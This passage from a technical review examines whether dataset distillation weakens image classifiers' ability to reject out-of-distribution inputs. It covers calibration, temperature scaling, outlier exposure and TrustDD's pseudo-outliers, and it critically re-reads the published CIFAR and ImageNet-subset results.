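On three of the four datasets the distilled set produced the better-calibrated network, and on CIFAR-10 the two are close, though the full-data figures average only two runs. Older methods did much worse. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error was 19.91% with DSA and 23.60% with DC, four to five times that of the full-data network. So distilled data don't always make a network more overconfident than real data do, and the effect depends heavily on the distillation method.

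If overconfidence were the main cause of poor rejection, MTT sets should produce much better detectors than DSA sets. But in the nearest available comparison, TESLA, a memory-saving version of MTT, had an AUROC within a point of DSA's on CIFAR-10 with real outliers. Zhu and colleagues used 50 images per class and Ma and colleagues used ten, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

### Have distilled images lost the useful information?

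Zhu and colleagues also argue that distillation discards information that is meaningful but irrelevant to the classification task. Their main evidence comes from singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into components and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. They decomposed the images in the full CIFAR-10 dataset and in MTT sets with 10, 30 and 50 images per class. For each dataset, they removed between 0% and 20% of the highest-ranked components, rebuilt the images from the rest, and trained a ConvNet on the result for 300 epochs, or passes through the data.

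Networks trained on the damaged distilled images lost much more accuracy than those trained on the damaged full dataset. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a distilled set concentrates its information in a few components and discards the rest. The experiment shows that distilled sets are fragile, but it compares a few hundred images with 50,000. A few hundred real photographs might be just as fragile, but the experiment did not test this.

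Zhu and colleagues also plotted the features inside both kinds of network with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The classes formed separate clusters only at the last layer of the full-data network, but at least one layer earlier in the network trained on distilled data. The researchers take this to mean that the middle layers of the distilled-data network had kept little information beyond the class labels.

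If a network keeps only the features that separate ten known classes, it has little information for recognizing that an image of a house number belongs to none of them. This could make the network worse at rejecting such images, but that is an inference from the t-SNE plots.

There is also evidence that distilled images hold more than class labels. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, measured how much each distilled image contributes by retraining a network without it:

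$$\text{influence}(s,x)=L\big(x;\,\theta^{\mathcal{S}\setminus s}\big)-L\big(x;\,\theta^{\mathcal{S}}\big)$$

Here $s$ is a distilled image, $x$ a real test image, $\theta^{\mathcal{S}}$ the weights after training on the whole distilled set and $\theta^{\mathcal{S}\setminus s}$ the weights after training without $s$. A large positive value means that removing $s$ made the network worse on $x$. Yang and colleagues then used a vision-language model to describe the test images and looked for patterns. One distilled car mostly helped with yellow cars, and another with cars in parking lots or garages. One distilled aeroplane was associated with planes parked on a runway, and another with jets in the sky.

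The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Information about yellow cars helps a model classify cars, so optimising a distilled set for classification is likely to preserve it. Rejecting an unfamiliar object may require information that doesn't help distinguish the known classes, and the influence scores don't measure that kind of information.

### What a network learns early in training

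Yang and colleagues claim more broadly that distilled sets mostly capture what a network would learn from real data early in training. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and a three-layer ConvNet, and compared gradient matching, trajectory matching, distribution matching and back-propagation through time (BPTT), which solves the original two-level problem by unrolling the training steps.

In the first experiment, they asked which networks trained on real images make the same predictions as a network trained on distilled data. They trained 520 networks on small random subsets of the real images, between 0.5% and 5% of the data, and kept only those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the distilled-data network's, which left 20 to 30 for each distillation method. They also trained a network on all the real images and stopped when its accuracy was closest to the distilled-data network's.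 That point always came within the first pass through the dataset. BPTT's network corresponded to 130 training steps on real images and the trajectory-matching network to 90, while the networks for distribution matching and gradient matching corresponded to only 40 and 35.

For all four methods, the distilled-data network agreed with the early-stopped networks on considerably more test images than with the subset-trained networks. The result also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for two newer distillation methods. The networks had similar accuracy, so the difference in agreement can't be explained by one group being right more often.

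In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed the usual test by training a network on real images and measuring how well it classified distilled ones. By step 150, it correctly classified every image distilled with BPTT or trajectory matching, and 70% to 80% of those from the other two methods. What the network learned after that improved its accuracy on real test images but not on distilled ones.

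The third experiment measured the curvature of the loss on distilled images while a network trained on real ones. High curvature means that the gradient is changing rapidly, as it does while a network is learning from those images. For BPTT and trajectory matching, curvature peaked and then flattened within 300 steps, about one and a half passes through the real data. By then, further training on the distilled images would have changed the network little. The peak came at around step 50 with one image per class and after step 100 with 50 images per class, so larger distilled sets cover more of the training process. For gradient matching and distribution matching, the curvature fluctuated too much to support any conclusion.

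None of these experiments used an OOD input, so any connection to rejection is a guess. A network may learn coarse differences between classes first, and only later the finer features that distinguish a CIFAR-10 photograph from other photographs. If so, a distilled set would supply the coarse differences and mostly omit the finer features, and accuracy would fall less than rejection. Yang and colleagues' results can't confirm this because they compared predicted labels on CIFAR-10 test images, and the two classifiers in the toy example agreed on every in-distribution label but still treated outliers in opposite ways.

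Differences in confidence are another reason for caution. An early-stopped network has had little time to build up large logits, but Zhu and colleagues found unusually large logits after training on distilled data. Yang and colleagues saw something similar with distribution matching. The network's predictions barely changed after step 50, but its test loss kept rising because it grew more confident in its wrong answers. A network trained to the end on a distilled set may therefore choose the same labels as an early-stopped network but with quite different confidence, and MSP uses that confidence as its score.

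Distilled images also differ from real images in ways that affect training. Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, but many distilled images contain values outside that range. When Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images to the normal range and retrained, accuracy fell from 58% to 44%, so the original accuracy depended partly on the out-of-range values. Adding between 2 and 50 real images per class to a set of ten distilled CIFAR-10 images per class could also reduce accuracy, even though networks trained only on real images improved steadily as they received more.

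This suggests another way distillation could weaken rejection, though it is also untested. If a network is trained only on distilled images, a real photograph of a cat is unlike anything in its training set, even when cats are a known class. The detection score then has to separate two groups of unfamiliar inputs, those that show known classes and those that don't. This is easier with a network trained on the full dataset, because its in-distribution test images look like its training images.

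### Is it only the fall in accuracy?

Distillation may weaken rejection only by lowering accuracy, without the separate effect on rejection that the explanations so far require. A less accurate classifier is usually a worse detector, and a ConvNet trained on 100 distilled images is much less accurate than one trained on 50,000 photographs.

The best-known evidence for this link comes from a closely related task, open-set recognition, which Vaze, Han and colleagues studied in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). A classifier learns some of the classes in a dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and must then flag images from the rest. Across the standard small benchmarks and three detection methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones was 0.95. Part of that probably reflects the datasets themselves, since MNIST is easy on both measures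 and Tiny ImageNet is hard on both.

Their ImageNet experiments avoid this problem by keeping the known classes fixed and comparing networks. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within a single family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. The main exception was a vision transformer, which did better on unknown classes than expected from its accuracy, but its earlier training had included some of those classes.

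Vaze and colleagues then improved the training of a standard classifier with longer runs, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. With MSP as the score, AUROC rose from a previously reported 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet. However, the changes could have improved detection directly as well as by raising accuracy.

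They justify the link through calibration. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so with unlimited data a network at the minimum would be perfectly calibrated. If networks with lower test error are closer to that ideal, their low-confidence predictions should be a better sign of error, including the errors they always make on images from unknown classes. The extension to unknown classes is weak because calibration concerns only the known ones. The two toy classifiers have identical calibration on the known classes, but one has an AUROC of 0% and the other 100%. The correlation is therefore empirical and can break, as Krumpl and colleagues found when they changed the training recipe of a fixed architecture. Distillation also changes the training but not the architecture, so their result may be a closer guide than the ResNet comparison.

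The CIFAR-10 results from Ma and colleagues fit the accuracy explanation fairly well. If AUROC rose linearly with accuracy between the result for one distilled image per class and the result for the full dataset, it would be 64.9% at the accuracy reached with ten images per class and 68.8% at the accuracy reached with fifty. The measured values were 64.06% and 66.08%, about one and three points lower. Most of the loss in AUROC therefore follows the loss in accuracy. However, one end of that line is itself a network trained on distilled data, and there is no particular reason to expect the relationship to be linear.

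The missing control is a set of networks trained on real images and matched for accuracy, which Yang and colleagues' selection procedure could provide. For a distilled set that gives 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one could train many networks on random subsets of real photographs, keep those with accuracy between 51% and 53%, and compute their AUROC on the same outliers. If their AUROC were also near 64%, distillation would have no special effect on rejection at that level of accuracy. If it were 72%, something other than accuracy would have to explain the eight-point difference.

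Early-stopped networks would make a second control. If they matched the distilled-data network's AUROC and the subset-trained networks beat it, that would favour the early-learning account. Both controls need only extra training runs on a small network, but nobody has published them. When Ma and colleagues distilled outliers too and trained other architectures on the result, accuracy fell while AUROC rose, which counts against accuracy as the full explanation.

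### Can confidence be corrected after training?

If overconfidence is at least part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to correct the network's confidence once training is over. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 67% at $T=1$ and 51% at $T=2$. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. Practitioners normally choose $T$ using labelled images held out from training.

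Besides label smoothing, Zhu and colleagues tried other methods that act during training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Zhu and colleagues report that existing methods often over-correct on distilled data and leave the network underconfident. In the abstract of the final version, published at ICCV in 2023, they go further and call such networks "not calibratable".

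Their own results don't support such a strong word. The table gives ECE in per cent, and lower is better. The last column is their proposed method, masked temperature scaling. BPTT appears in their paper as RTP.

| Distillation method and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Masked temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTT, CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 7.45 | 1.20 |
| MTT, CIFAR-100 | 5.95 | 7.76 | 2.18 |
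| MTT, Tiny ImageNet | 15.78 | 2.44 | 2.26 |
| MTT, ImageNette | 8.68 | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| BPTT, CIFAR-10 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 2.22 |
| BPTT, CIFAR-100 | 29.71 | 23.72 | 10.14 |
| DC, CIFAR-10 | 23.60 | 5.00 | 10.39 |
| DSA, CIFAR-10 | 19.91 | 1.95 | 1.70 |

Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the error in five of the eight settings, and by nine tenths with DSA. It did not reduce the error for the only three networks that started below 6%, which had the least to correct. For one of these, BPTT on CIFAR-10, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. The training-time methods also had mixed results. Mixup cut DC's error on CIFAR-10 from 23.60% to 1.83% but raised MTT's from 4.93% to 21.06%.

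The most quoted failure, MTT on CIFAR-10, is also uncertain. In the main results, the error after temperature scaling is 7.45%, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A later table in the same paper lists temperature scaling as the best existing method for that setting, with an error of 3.64%, which would be an improvement on the uncorrected network. Both numbers appear in the first preprint and in its later revision. The introduction also misquotes errors of 7.79%, 14.09% and 26.18% as CIFAR-10 results, when the accompanying figure lists them under CIFAR-100.

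### What masking does

In masked temperature scaling, Zhu and colleagues set a random share of the logits to zero while fitting the temperature $T$, which makes the logits smaller and more varied. They then apply the fitted $T$ to the unmasked logits. The share ranged from 10% to 80% depending on the dataset and distillation method, so some of the benefit may come from tuning it. The method had a lower error than ordinary temperature scaling in seven of the eight settings, though by less than 0.3 points in three of them, and a clearly higher error with DC.

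The final classifier is still an ordinary temperature-scaled network, with a different value of $T$. This weakens the claim that networks trained on distilled data cannot be calibrated. If masking finds a temperature that reduces the calibration error for MTT on CIFAR-10 to 1.20%, then a good temperature exists and the ordinary procedure failed to find it. Setting $T=1$ leaves the network unchanged, so if scaling increases the error, the chosen temperature was wrong.

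The data used to fit the temperature may be to blame. Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature $T$ on a tenth of the distilled images, which is only 50 synthetic images for CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class. The resulting temperature may not suit real photographs. Whoever distils a dataset has the real images and could fit $T$ on a few hundred of them, or publish a recommended temperature with the distilled set. This would be worth trying before concluding that the network is at fault. However, fitting $T$ on real images requires data beyond the distilled set, which someone who receives only the distilled images may not have.

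The study's second technique, masked distillation training, changes the distilled set. It randomly sets 10% of the synthetic images' values to zero before each comparison with the real data during optimisation. This is meant to stop the images from relying on the information that is easiest to extract and make them capture other structure as well. With MTT, it reduced the uncorrected error on all four datasets, for example from 15.78% to 7.44% on Tiny ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 1.26 points. The resulting sets also lost accuracy more slowly in the singular-value test. Combining both techniques was worse than masked temperature scaling alone on three of the four datasets, apparently because the second correction overshot.

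### Better calibration does not mean better rejection

Even perfect calibration might do nothing for rejection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For an in-distribution input $x$, an OOD input $x'$ and any strictly increasing function $h$,

$$S(x)>S(x')\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h(S(x))>h(S(x'))$$

and every pair stays in the same order after rescaling. In the earlier example with eight scores, squaring them all makes the network look far less confident, but 12 of the 16 pairs are still in the right order and AUROC is still 75%. FPR95 doesn't change either, because the threshold that accepts 95% of known images moves along with the scores.

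Temperature scaling is this kind of rescaling when the score is the maximum logit, since it divides every score by the same number. It also preserves the order of MSP scores when there are two classes. With three or more classes, MSP depends on all the logits, and changing the temperature can reorder inputs. For example, if one input has logits of 3, 0 and 0 and another has 3, 2 and −9, their top probabilities are 91% and 73% at $T=1$, but 40% and 45% at $T=10$. Temperature scaling can therefore shift the AUROC of MSP a little in either direction, but a temperature chosen for good calibration on known classes does not tend to improve it.

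ECE and AUROC can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. For example, two classifiers might both be right on 80% of known images. The first gives every input, including outliers, a confidence of 80%. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50% because its confidence doesn't distinguish outliers from known images. The second gives known images 99% and outliers 98%. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 19%, but its AUROC is 100% because a threshold between the two values separates known images from outliers perfectly.

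Masked distillation training, mixup and the other training-time methods produce different networks, so they could substantially change how the scores rank. Zhu and colleagues report no AUROC or FPR95 for any of these methods.

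## Does distilling outliers as well restore rejection?

Correcting a network's confidence after training barely changes which inputs get the highest scores, so the network has to learn something different to reject outliers better. The most direct approach is to put outliers into the training data. Ma and colleagues' Trustworthy Dataset Distillation (TrustDD) does this by distilling a small set of outliers alongside the known classes.

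TrustDD raised AUROC on all seven datasets it was tested on. On CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, it recovered about half of the AUROC lost to distillation, and on the digit datasets it recovered nearly all of it. But training with example outliers also improves models trained on the full data. When both kinds of model are trained with outliers, those trained on distilled photographs still have a much lower AUROC than those trained on the full data.

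### Training on example outliers

TrustDD builds on outlier exposure, a technique for networks trained on full datasets. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier on two kinds of image, labelled images from the known classes and unlabelled images from none of them. On the second kind, the loss rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over the classes:

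$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big],\qquad H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log f_c(x')$$

Here $x$ is a known image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, $f_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count.

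With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at $\ln 10=2.30$, when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1. If it gives one class 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the loss is $-\tfrac{1}{10}(\ln 0.91+9\ln 0.01)=4.15$. Nearly all of that comes from the nine small probabilities, so the loss mainly penalizes the network for ruling classes out. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $f_c-1/K$. A training step therefore lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09, and the derivatives reach zero only when all ten logits are equal.

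This term assigns different losses to the two toy classifiers from the previous section, which had identical losses on both known classes. For an outlier at $x=10$, the classifier with 50% confidence has a loss of $\ln 2=0.69$, while the one with a logit gap of 30 has a loss of about 15. However, an outlier at $x=10$ does not directly constrain the classifier's output at $x=-10$. The example outliers have to be varied enough for low confidence to generalize to kinds of input that the training set lacks.

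With photographs, the benefit of training on outliers does carry over to other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, and tested on different outlier datasets. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images so that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. With MSP as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier whose training outliers were all natural photographs could also detect emojis and letters from street signs.

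### Outliers at both levels

In TrustDD the real training data consist of known-class images $\mathcal{T}_{\text{in}}$ and outliers $\mathcal{T}_{\text{out}}$, and the synthetic data consist of two matching sets, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{out}}$. The two-level problem keeps its form, but the loss on real data, $L^{\mathcal{T}}$, and the loss on synthetic data, $L^{\mathcal{S}}$, now each have an outlier term:

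$$L^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{x'\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{out}}}H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))$$

$$L^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{(s,y)\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(s)\big]+\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{s'\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{out}}}H(\mathcal{U};f(s'))$$

The inner level trains a network to classify the synthetic known images and give low-confidence predictions on the synthetic outliers. The outer level checks whether that network can also classify real images and give low-confidence predictions on real outliers. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary distillation. Ma and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ and report that varying it between 0.3 and 0.7 made little difference.

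Like the methods it extends, TrustDD replaces the full problem with matching. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect or generate the real outliers.
2. Start $\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}$ from randomly chosen known images and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{out}}$ from randomly chosen outliers.
3. Take a network and train it for a few steps on both synthetic sets, using $L^{\mathcal{S}}$. With DSA the network carries over from the previous round, and with MTT it starts from an expert's saved weights.
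4. Compute the matching loss. DSA compares the gradients of the combined loss on synthetic and real data. MTT compares the student's weights with those of an expert, whose training data now include outliers.
5. Adjust the pixels in both synthetic sets to lower the matching loss, and return to step 3.

Anyone who trains on the finished set also has to use the two-term loss. The outliers have no class, but the uniform target works like a label of 10% for each of ten classes. By default, the set has as many distilled outliers as distilled known images, so CIFAR-10 at IPC=10 has 200 images instead of 100. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 known images fixed, varied the number of outliers, and recommend using between 50 and 150.

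A more compact version had no separate outliers. It still used the combined loss on real data but distilled everything into a single synthetic set with ordinary class labels, in the hope that those images could carry both kinds of information. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 52% to about 40%, and AUROC from about 64% to 60%, below the result without any outliers.

Their explanation is that outlier information took up room that the known classes needed. The loss formula shows how much room it could take. $H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))$ is the average of ten ordinary classification losses, one for each possible label. To reproduce the effect of one outlier exactly, a set with single-class labels would need ten copies of that image, labelled "cat", "ship" and so on. At IPC=10, those copies would fill a tenth of the whole set. Optimised images may approximate the effect with fewer images, but a separate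 outlier set needs only one.

### Making outliers by damaging known images

For real outliers, Ma and colleagues used 300K Random Images, a collection from the outlier-exposure literature. In a test at IPC=10, this collection raised AUROC from 63.36% without outliers to 70.12%, compared with only 66.81% for Gaussian noise, 66.71% for uniform noise and 66.33% for SVHN house numbers.

A suitable collection isn't always available, so they also made pseudo-outliers by corrupting the known images themselves. They call training on these pseudo-outlier exposure. Each image gets one of four corruptions:

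- **Jigsaw** cuts the image into patches (six to eight, by their description) and shuffles them.
- **Invert** replaces each value $x$ in some of the colour channels by $1-x$.
- **Mosaic** blurs the image until it is unrecognisable.
- **Speckle** replaces each pixel value $x$ by $x+xr$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and caps the result at 1. A value of 0.4 ends up somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and a black pixel stays black.

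For digits, they added flips, because a mirrored 4 is no longer a 4. They left out digits that look the same when flipped, such as 0 and 8.

Researchers had used similar corruptions before TrustDD. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) lists jigsaw, speckle-noised and colour-inverted training images among its validation outliers, which help to choose a method's settings. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) credits these sets to Hendrycks and co-workers. TrustDD adds the steps of training on the corrupted images and distilling them.

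Ma and colleagues argue that a corruption must noticeably change what the image shows. Otherwise the outlier term would teach the network to doubt its own classes. It isn't obvious that all four corruptions meet this condition. A cat with its red channel inverted still has the outline of a cat, and multiplying its pixels by random factors between one and two probably leaves the outline visible too. Their results for single corruptions, on CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, don't follow the loss of the class either:

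| Corruption | None | Mosaic | Invert | Jigsaw | Speckle | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 64.06 | 64.74 | 66.48 | 69.33 | 70.67 | 72.50 |

Mosaic, which is meant to make the image unrecognisable, barely helped, while speckle alone provided over three quarters of the total gain. This may mean the network mostly learns to reject unusual textures, a form of covariate shift, and learns less about unknown classes. If so, it might also reject a grainy photograph of a dog that it should accept and label correctly, but the study doesn't test this.

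### How much rejection comes back

The table gives MSP AUROC for the same ConvNets as before, averaged over the real outlier collections and excluding the noise tests. The CIFAR rows are for DSA. The last three columns are for models trained on the full data without outliers, with real outliers, and with pseudo-outliers.

| Dataset | IPC | Distilled, none | Distilled, real | Distilled, pseudo | Full, none | Full, real | Full, pseudo |
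|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 95.70 | 99.71 | 99.25 | 99.32 | 99.99 | 99.92 |
| SVHN | 10 | 84.13 | 96.75 | 95.52 | 96.61 | 99.98 | 99.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 54.91 | 63.89 | 61.73 | 79.95 | 93.21 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.06 | 71.30 | 72.50 | 79.95 | 93.21 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 66.08 | 73.74 | 76.75 | 79.95 | 93.21 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 58.53 | 66.85 | 72.66 | 66.71 | 77.77 | 82.09 |
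| ImageNette | 1 | 59.52 | 65.35 | 67.23 | 82.91 | 84.52 | 88.01 |
| ImageMisc | 1 | 58.88 | 64.44 | 64.01 | 83.19 | 83.94 | 84.66 |
| ImageFruit | 1 | 51.18 | 56.90 | 57.14 | 67.74 | 69.01 | 74.87 |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint, whose first and revised versions give the same main results. *Pattern Recognition* published the study in 2025, according to lead author Shijie Ma's dblp page.

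Distilling real outliers worked best on the digit dataset, SVHN. The network trained this way matched the full-data model on AUROC and accepted 19% of outliers at the 95% threshold, compared with 23% for the full-data model and 71% for ordinary distillation. Its accuracy stayed near 78%, far below the full-data model's 96%, so a classifier can recover its ability to reject outliers without recovering its accuracy.

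On CIFAR-10, no model trained on a distilled set matched the AUROC of the model trained on the full data without pseudo-outliers. At 10 images per class, adding pseudo-outliers raised AUROC by 8.4 points, but the network still accepted 82% of real outliers, down from 90%. At 50 images per class, AUROC reached 76.75%, 3 points below the full-data model without pseudo-outliers and more than 15 points below the full-data model with them.

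CIFAR-100 is the only photograph dataset on which a model trained on a distilled set clearly outperformed the plain full-data model, by 6 points. The plain model was a weak baseline, though, accepting 91% of outliers. The model trained on the distilled set with pseudo-outliers accepted 75%, and the full-data model with pseudo-outliers accepted 61%.

With one image per class, networks trained on the ImageNet subsets gained 5 to 8 points in detection but remained poor detectors, accepting 87% to 92% of outliers even with pseudo-outliers. Their accuracy also improved. On ImageNette, it rose from 47.88% to 55.72% with pseudo-outliers and to 57.00% with real ones. Ma and colleagues don't explain this. When a network has only ten known images to learn from, adding ten more of any kind may keep it from fitting accidental details.

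Accuracy hardly changed in the other settings, which supports the claim that TrustDD doesn't sacrifice classification. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, pseudo-outliers changed accuracy by less than half a point at ten or fifty images per class. Real outliers lowered it by about 1.5 points in each of those settings.

### Comparing like with like

A distilled set with outliers and a full dataset without them differ in two ways at once. Giving both sides pseudo-outliers isolates the effect of distillation, and the retention formula from earlier then gives the share of above-chance performance that survives:

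| Dataset | IPC | Accuracy retention | Rejection retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98% | 99% |
| SVHN | 10 | 81% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 29% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 65% | 63% |
| ImageNette | 1 | 58% | 45% |
| ImageMisc | 1 | 48% | 40% |
| ImageFruit | 1 | 39% | 29% |

Without outliers, rejection retention is lower than accuracy retention on every dataset. With pseudo-outliers on both sides, the two are within two points of each other on CIFAR-10, and rejection retention is higher on SVHN. On the ImageNet subsets, the gap shrinks from between 17 and 27 points to between 8 and 12. Real outliers help less on CIFAR-10, where rejection retention is 55% and accuracy retention is 64% at IPC=50.

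Pseudo-outliers therefore seem to fix the loss specific to rejection, at least on the small images, but they don't fix the general loss from replacing 50,000 photographs with a few hundred synthetic images. For CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, 53% retention corresponds to a gap of almost 20 points of AUROC. The earlier caveats about retention and the missing standard deviations still apply.

Accuracy doesn't determine AUROC once the training objective includes outliers, which bears on whether distillation weakens rejection only by lowering accuracy. At IPC=10 on CIFAR-10, adding pseudo-outliers raised AUROC from 64.06% to 72.50%, while accuracy barely changed, from 51.74% to 51.91%. Twenty distilled images, ten of known classes and ten of real outliers, gave nearly the same AUROC as a hundred ordinary distilled images (63.89% against 64.06%), with an accuracy of only 32%.

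The improvement from pseudo-outliers does not prove that ordinary distillation damages rejection by some separate route. They raised AUROC by 8.4 points for the distilled set, but by 12.3 points for the full-data model, which nothing had damaged. Because pseudo-outliers help in both cases, the improvement is little evidence of what went wrong with the distilled set.

### Are damaged images better than real outliers?

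Ma and colleagues conclude that pseudo-outliers beat real ones even though they need no extra data. Much of the reported advantage comes from the noise tests. The table shows the lead of pseudo-outliers over real ones in points of AUROC at IPC=10, calculated from the study's detailed results:

| Setting | Five real collections | With two noise sets added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DSA | 1.2 | 3.7 |
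| CIFAR-10, TESLA | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DSA | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TESLA | 12.5 | 21.4 |

The 21.4-point lead that the paper quotes for pseudo-outliers on CIFAR-100 with TESLA comes mostly from the two noise sets. Pseudo-outliers separated noise from photographs perfectly there, while real outliers gave an AUROC of only 56% to 57%. This is an impressive improvement on the noise failure described earlier. The TESLA network for CIFAR-10 accepted 99.58% of Gaussian noise images without outliers, 97.79% with real outliers and 22.33% with pseudo-outliers. Surprisingly, the real outliers, which were 100 distilled photographs of miscellaneous things, barely reduced the failure.

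The comparison is also unfair, because the speckle in the training outliers and the noise in the test both disturb each pixel at random. According to the study, training outliers should not overlap with test outliers. Speckled photographs and pure noise don't literally overlap, but they are similar enough that we can infer little from the noise results about unfamiliar inputs in general.

Excluding noise, the lead on CIFAR-10 with DSA is 1.2 points. The study reports both 70.12% (in the test of different outlier sources) and 71.30% (in the main results) for what appears to be the same experiment, a difference of about the same size. Real and pseudo-outliers are therefore best treated as tied on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 lead is too large to dismiss this way.

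The advantage of pseudo-outliers varied with the test set. On CIFAR-100 with DSA, they raised AUROC by 14 to 16 points against Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, but by only 4 points against Places365, where real outliers did slightly better. On CIFAR-10, real outliers also did slightly better against Places365 and Texture. Ma and colleagues shrank the outlier images to fit the network, using ready-made resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. If shrinking leaves fine pixel-level artefacts, a network that has learned to treat speckle as a sign of an outlier might detect those artefacts instead of the unfamiliar content. This is a guess, but repeating the test with a different resizing method would settle it.

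The digit sets have the opposite bias, which favors real outliers. Real outliers did better there, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because corrupted digits cover too narrow a range of content. But the real training outliers were photographs, as were most of the test outliers for SVHN. When the test outliers looked more like the known class, the results were mixed. On MNIST, models trained with pseudo-outliers accepted less of the clothing than those trained with real outliers (1.89% compared with 4.10%) but more of the letters (6.59% compared with 2.67%).

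They argue that pseudo-outliers work because these are near-OOD examples, difficult cases just outside the known classes from which the network learns a tight boundary. They use the same idea to explain why pseudo-outliers did worse than real ones on CIFAR-10 at IPC=1 but overtook them as the set grew, since more images can trace the boundary more accurately. Testing this explanation on CIFAR-10 would require a near-OOD comparison with CIFAR-100, which is missing.

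Research on full datasets is mixed on whether synthetic outliers help. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using noise-distorted images as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. This is hard to reconcile with the strong result for speckle. The optimised outliers may no longer be recognisable as speckle, 100 images may be too few for the classifier to learn such a shortcut, or the shortcut may work on the test collections. Nobody has compared these possibilities.

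The best corruption also depends on the dataset. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) studied Waterbirds, where the background of each photograph is strongly correlated with the bird's class. Shuffling the pixels that show the bird gave better detection than adding Gaussian noise, because noise also corrupts the background, and a good outlier for this dataset keeps the familiar background and destroys only the bird.

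More elaborate synthesis can compete with real outliers. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create 100,000 outliers for CIFAR-100. A classifier trained on them had a slightly lower AUROC than one trained with 300K Random Images (90.15% against 91.34%), but a much better FPR95 (40.31% against 54.32%). So TrustDD is not the only evidence that a network can learn rejection from artificial outliers. It remains unclear whether distillation could compress outliers of that quality into a hundred images.

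### Is it the distilling that helps?

TrustDD uses twice as many images as the baseline, so part of its gain could come from the extra images. Ma and colleagues checked this by comparing sets with the same total number of images. Going from 100 to 200 images raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 1.2 points when all the images showed known classes, and by about 3.5 points when half were pseudo-outliers.

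The second figure understates the benefit because it compares a larger TrustDD set with a smaller one. Combined with the main results, these gains imply an AUROC of about 65% for 200 known-class images and 72.5% for 100 known-class images plus 100 pseudo-outliers. With 100 images in total, half of them pseudo-outliers, AUROC would be about 69%, still five points above that for 100 known-class images, so size explains little of the gain.

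Using half of a fixed image budget for outliers leaves half as many images for the known classes. The claim that accuracy doesn't suffer comes from sets where outliers were added to the known images rather than replacing them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 52% with ten known images per class to 61% with fifty, so someone limited to 200 images in total would probably give up some accuracy for better rejection.

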